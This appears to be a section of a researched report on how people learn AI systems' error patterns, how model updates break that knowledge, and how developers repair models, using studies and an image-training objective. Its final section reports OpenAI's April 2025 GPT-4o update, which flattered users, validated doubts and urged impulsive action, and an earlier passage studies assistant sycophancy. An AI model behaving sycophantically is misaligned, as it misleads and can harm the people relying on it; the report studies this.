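One way to avoid misapplied lessons is to show a warning only when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), three of the researchers behind Deblinder, tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with a warning next to cases from two groups where the AI did poorly. A typical warning said that the AI was only 20% accurate for this type of case.

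The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its error rate exactly. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other. The warnings were therefore correct, and participants didn't have to remember them or work out when they applied.

Even in these favourable conditions, the benefit was modest. On the reviews and the birds, people who saw warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. On the satellite images, overall accuracy did not differ significantly, probably because people were already about 90% accurate by themselves.

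The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, which contained two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the woodpeckers apart when they worked alone. They did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and the warning restored their accuracy. In this task, people also learned from the warning which two birds the AI confused, so they knew the alternative to its answer.

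The warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on either group of hotel reviews where the AI was weak, although they should have been even easier to use for this task. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is wrong four times in five, someone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right four times in five. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do when the AI was probably wrong. If so, "this is probably fake, because the AI usually gets short reviews wrong" might have worked better than a percentage, though they didn't test this.

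Warnings may have another benefit. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, people who got them seemed to rely more on the AI in the ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. Knowing where a system fails may make it seem more dependable elsewhere. The evidence is weak, because accuracy on those cases wasn't significantly higher with warnings than with the AI's answers alone, and people's ratings of their trust in the AI didn't change significantly either.

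Users can also act on a warning by changing how they ask. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user. Sixty people completed ranking tasks alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. Some received general training, and others received training about sycophancy. Afterwards, the assistant copied fewer of the users' wrong rankings, but its advice still reflected their mistakes.

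### Do people notice where the errors are?

Explicit teaching would be less necessary if people picked up error patterns by watching a system work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with Microsoft Research, on how people react to the errors they see. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard tasks, because failing at an easy task makes a system seem unpredictable.

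In the experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so people did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

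| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.21 |

People bid only six cents less for a chance to use the tool after seeing five errors than after seeing one. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

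Which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference to the average bid, which was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The difference was not significant. But people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

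These averages can't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for hard ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Anthis and colleagues suggest next telling some participants about the error pattern, which would test whether a warning adds anything to experience.

### How long does a warning stay true?

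A warning describes one version of a system, and developers now replace their models every few months or faster. Epoch AI's October and November tests, described earlier, had different models at the top. Stringham and colleagues published their study in December 2025, but its lessons were about GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been far behind the best models for years.

An update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together even if the new model is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but its errors are on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may accept more wrong predictions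 than before.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which people judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned four cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and people could always work out the answer themselves for no reward. To make money, they had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. People earned more when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced errors on other kinds of box, they did worse than people whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to learn the pattern again.

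The researchers measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}.$$

Suppose the library's assistant used to answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly and now answers 85 correctly, including 68 of the original 80. Its compatibility score is 68/80, or 0.85. It makes fewer errors overall, but 12 of its 15 errors are on questions it used to get right.

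Such changes still happen with recent language models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of several models on grading how relevant passages were to search queries, and kept the instructions the same between versions. One version of Google's Gemini Flash Lite agreed with human grades more often than the version before it, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly. Some updates were worse overall. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6%, though with another set it raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer who had learned where the old model went wrong would have had to check the new one for errors from scratch.

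Users may not know that the system has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots answered the same questions every day for a month. In late September, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface. The most visible sign was a renamed option, but the chatbot's judgements abruptly became more cautious. On five of the eight measures, every daily result after the change fell outside the range of the earlier results.

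When users know they have a new model, some explore it afresh. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had settled into a routine with the old model, but when they switched it became about as varied as a typical beginner's. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found only small changes in how people used chatbots over time, which suggests that habits are hard to shift. Neither study measured what people believed about the models' errors, so they can't show whether people stop believing an old warning when it is no longer true.

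People who see an out-of-date warning may waste time checking answers that are now reliable. They may also trust answers that have become unreliable, since the warning doesn't cover them. This misplaced trust could be a serious problem if warnings make people rely more on the answers they don't cover, as Cabrera and colleagues suspect.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions with the new model. For known patterns, this takes little work. The library could save 100 questions about large-print books, run them on every new version of its assistant, and withdraw the warning when the error rate falls to the general level. IntegrAI's lessons would take more work to update, because they also depend on when people rely on the AI, which may change with the new version. Saved questions can't reveal weaknesses on topics they don't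 cover, so the librarians would also need to check a fresh sample of answers to other questions.

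## Does acting on error patterns improve models?

A warning about large-print books does not make the library's assistant better at finding them. Developers can also try to fix the assistant itself, and the best fix depends on what causes the errors.

| Repair | Pattern it suits | Example from the library |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The model lacks a skill or has seen too few cases of some kind | It ignores what users say they have already tried |
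| Corrected labels | Whoever judged the training examples kept making the same mistake | Evaluators approved answers that cited nonexistent reviews |
| Changed instructions or tools | The model could do the task but lacks information | It can't search the catalogue for large-print editions |
| An added check | Errors are hard to prevent but easy to detect | It recommends novels that aren't in any catalogue |
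| A corrected test | The outputs are right and the answer key is wrong | The key still has last year's opening hours |

Training a model to match a wrong answer key makes the model worse, so it makes sense to rule out a faulty test first. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinicians confirmed these verdicts, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Still, if every model misses a question, someone should check its answer key before the question is used for training.

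Even when the test is sound, the cause of an error pattern is usually a guess. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, makes this point about its own results. A low score shows that a model can't do something, but only a training experiment can show whether more data would help.

### How to judge a repair

Suppose the library gives its assistant a tool that searches the catalogue for large-print editions. To find out whether the tool works, the librarians should ask the old and new versions the same fresh questions about large-print books. Reusing the questions the assistant originally got wrong could mislead them, because the developers may have built the tool around those questions. So could comparing the new version with last month's error rate, because a topic picked for its bad results may look better this month without any repair.

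To judge whether acting on an error pattern helped, researchers also need to know what the same effort would have achieved if nobody had looked for a pattern. More training data often improves a model, whatever the data contains. When Cabrera and colleagues retrained their glasses classifier, even web images chosen without regard to its weaknesses improved it. A fair comparison might train one copy of a model on 600 examples of the weakness and another copy on 600 ordinary examples.

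A repair can also cause new errors elsewhere. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 questions are about large print, and the repair cuts the error rate on them from 35% to 15%. That prevents eight errors. If it also raises the error rate on the other 960 questions from 14% to 15%, it causes nearly ten. The librarians would probably notice only the improvement, because an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 70 answers from each version, while the same chance of detecting the damage requires about 19,000.

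### Agents that edit their own instructions

An agent's behaviour depends on its model and on the software around the model, called a harness, which includes the agent's instructions, tools and rules for recovering from errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models repair their own harnesses in three steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks. For each failure, the system records what the automatic checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit was involved. Failures with identical records form a group.
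2. The same model reads about the groups and proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure.
3. The system tests each edit on the original tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the agent passes at least as many tasks as before in both sets and more in at least one. It then merges the surviving edits and starts again.

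The records include the agent's behaviour because two runs can end with a missing file for different reasons. In one run, an agent using the model Qwen3.5 wrote the required file, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. After such errors, the new harness prompts the agent to create the missing file at once. Another model, MiniMax M2.5, tended to get stuck in loops, so its new harness prompts it to try a different approach after 50 tool messages.

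The table shows the share of attempts that passed in the second set of tasks, before and after the edits.

| Model | Command-line tasks | Software repair | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine results improved, and some of the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The smallest gain, GLM-5's on software repair, was one extra success in 66 attempts.

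The figures probably overstate the method's benefit, though, because the system used the second set of tasks to help choose which edits to keep. An edit that does nothing has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing by luck, and the system tries many edits. A third set of tasks, held back until the end, would give a fairer result. The main results also lack a comparison with untargeted edits. The original harness was little more than a short prompt and some basic tools, so good general advice might have helped nearly as much.

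### New examples built around failures

Yuan and Qian (2026) compared targeted and untargeted effort in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*. Their system, Forge, uses failures to rewrite a model's prompt and to create new examples for improving the next prompt.

Forge first describes each failure in terms that could apply to other tasks. One agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify. It followed five and missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. For the same reason, an agent on a payment app accepted only two of ten requests. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search".

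When rewriting the prompt stops helping, a language model writes new examples based on each kind of failure, and a second model checks them. For instance, one question asked which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular awards ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge wrote four kinds of new question based on this failure.

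| Kind | What the new question asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same requirement, new subject | Full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Opposite requirement | Professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| One decisive change | Professional name of the actor in the original question | Michael J. Fox |
| Added distractions | Full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

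With only the first kind, a model might learn to give everyone's full name. The second and third kinds teach it when not to.

To find out which parts of Forge mattered, Yuan and Qian added them one at a time and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks.

| What the system used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.66 |
| Rewritten prompts | 64.17 |
| Rewritten prompts and new examples based on random old ones | 62.38 |
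| Rewritten prompts and new examples based on recorded failures | 68.24 |
| The same, with all four kinds of example | 72.18 |

Rewriting the prompts produced about half of the total gain. Adding examples based on failures raised the score, while adding examples based on random cases lowered it slightly, which is good evidence that targeting failures helped. These results are also cleaner than those for Self-Harness because the test questions weren't used to choose the prompts. However, a rival method outscored Forge on a benchmark for following instructions, 61.63 to 54.52.

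Yuan and Qian then gave Forge's examples to three other programs for improving prompts and to a method that trains the model itself. Scores rose in all 12 comparisons. The trained model's scores on three benchmarks rose from 57 to 65, 69 to 73 and 43 to 51, with the same number of training steps. But the comparison here was with the original data alone, not with an equal number of random new examples, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data.

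Self-Harness and Forge both used the benchmarks' automatic scoring, rather than human judgment, to decide which outputs were wrong. This scoring can mark an acceptable answer wrong, as it did with the question about Marty McFly. Most people would accept "Michael J. Fox" as the right answer. Teaching the model to give the name in the answer key raises its score, but correcting the key would have been better.

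### Image models trained on marked faults

Some researchers have used the errors people marked in generated images to repair image models. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model trained on the collection described earlier, in which people clicked on implausible parts of images. For a new image, the reward model predicts a quality score and a map of the faulty regions.

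The researchers then trained an image model to improve those regions and leave the rest alone. For each prompt, the original model and the model in training start from the same random noise and each produce an image. Training aims to maximise

$$J = r(I_{\text{new}}) - \beta \,\lVert (1 - M) \odot (I_{\text{old}} - I_{\text{new}}) \rVert.$$

Here $r$ is the predicted quality of the new image, and $M$ is 1 inside the faulty regions of the old image and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying point by point, so the second term measures only changes outside the faulty regions. $\beta$ sets the penalty for those changes.

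Xing and colleagues compared training with the penalty to the same training without it. They chose 100 prompts for which the original model, the now very old Stable Diffusion 1.4, had produced obvious faults. Eleven people compared each new image with the original.

| Compared with the original image | Training without the penalty | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer visible faults | 54% | 56% |
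| More visible faults | 23% | 7% |
| Worse match to the prompt | 23% | 7% |

The penalty hardly changed the share of images that improved, but it cut the damage by more than two thirds. Counting only the improved images would have missed nearly all of this benefit.

Training a model to avoid marked errors can fail if the marks are skewed. In *DiffDoctor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that earlier collections of marked images contained so many badly drawn hands and faces that a fault detector trained on them flagged almost all hands and faces, including good ones. When the researchers trained an image model to avoid whatever this detector flagged, its pictures became blurry. They think this happened because the detector penalized nearly every picture.

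The researchers corrected the balance by adding real photographs and having people label about 2,000 difficult images. The improved detector then labelled many more images, bringing the total to over a million. This repaired the labels, as swapping the votes against correct refusals did on LMArena, and made the training work. The share of faulty images from the model FLUX.1, as measured by the detector itself, fell from 82.66% to 22.00%.

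That figure isn't an independent measure, since the training was designed to lower the detector's readings. When 24 people compared images from before and after the repair, they chose the repaired one as less faulty 63.64% of the time. If people always preferred a clean image to a faulty one and otherwise tossed a coin, the detector's figures would imply

$$0.5 + \frac{0.8266 - 0.2200}{2} \approx 0.80.$$

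By the same reasoning, a preference of 64% corresponds to a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of faulty images, not 61. People may have overlooked some faults, so the true improvement could be larger. On general quality, they chose the repaired images 51.14% of the time, barely above chance.

A fault detector can also help correct an image while the model is still generating it. *DIAMOND* (2026) describes a method that does this without retraining, although it depends on how good the detector is. Detectors may not need many labels, since *ArtifactLens* (2026) reports that hundreds are enough. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) proposes training translation models on professional translators' error annotations from WMT, which researchers had previously used only for evaluation.

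### Notes that didn't help a robot

Knowing about a failure doesn't always make it fixable. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition for simulated household robots. AI agents reviewed the robot's earlier attempts and wrote notes on where it had failed. The researchers gave these notes to GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that watched the robot and could call in GPT-6 Astra when the robot got stuck. Astra would take over briefly, then hand control back to the robot's usual controller.

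The researchers tested this on eight instances of two tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. The robot scored zero on all eight, and the usual controller alone also scored zero on these tasks. After each rescue, control returned to a controller that couldn't do the precise final step, and the notes couldn't fix that. The scoring may also have hidden some progress, because it gave no credit for a part that was almost attached. The researchers also had to keep trimming the notes during training, because the controller stopped making some of its early mistakes.

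In the researchers' experience, changes to Astra's tools mattered more than the wording of its prompts. When Astra estimated positions from the camera image alone, it missed objects by centimetres, so they gave it depth measurements. When long drives made the robot fall over, they limited its speed. After practising 14 tasks, Astra controlled the robot throughout each one and averaged 0.639 out of 1, compared with 0.108 for the usual controller. These scores don't show how much any one change helped, and the researchers had picked the tasks partly because Astra did better on them in trials.

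Larchenko and colleagues also tried human corrections. Operators took over from points where the robot had failed, and the researchers added 70 recordings of these corrections to the training data for setting up a coffee station. The robot then scored 0.367, compared with 0.267 for a copy trained only on ordinary demonstrations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.131).

Scripted recoveries raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. When the task was hanging pictures, they fixed the targeted failure, but the robot still couldn't complete the task. As the main training continued, the ordinary controller made up most of the difference without these corrections.

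### Visual errors and longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer is a popular general remedy, but it helps with some errors more than others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with errors involving text and symbols. This may be because a model that has misread a picture bases its extra reasoning on the misreading.

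The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 73% doesn't describe ordinary use. But the design would be useful for checking repairs, because the questions come in groups of four close variants and the models answer each variant several times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every try in only 85.8% of groups. A repair that works on one wording may therefore fail on another.

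Tools seem to reduce visual errors more than extra reasoning does. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 22 visual benchmarks. Raising one model's reasoning setting from second-highest to highest multiplied its token costs by 2.7 and raised its average score by 0.7 points. Giving eight models a memory for intermediate results and tools for zooming in, locating objects, reading text, measuring depth and searching the web raised average scores by 9.7 to 12.6 points.

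Some of that gain came from web searches rather than better visual perception. But GPT-6 Luna's average score also rose from about 25 to 44 on the five benchmarks for counting and locating objects, which depend most on visual perception. The tools also caused some new errors. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 44.7 to 37.1 on one test of whether models describe things that aren't there.

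### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also train a model on people's judgements without first asking what those judgements reward. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

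The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the votes, together with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the votes.

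Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the impressions of a few experts and released the model, which it later said was "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users approved of the answers, so if users liked being flattered, flattery would count as an improvement in the trial.

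On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It published both accounts within days of withdrawing the update, too early to show whether any of these changes worked.
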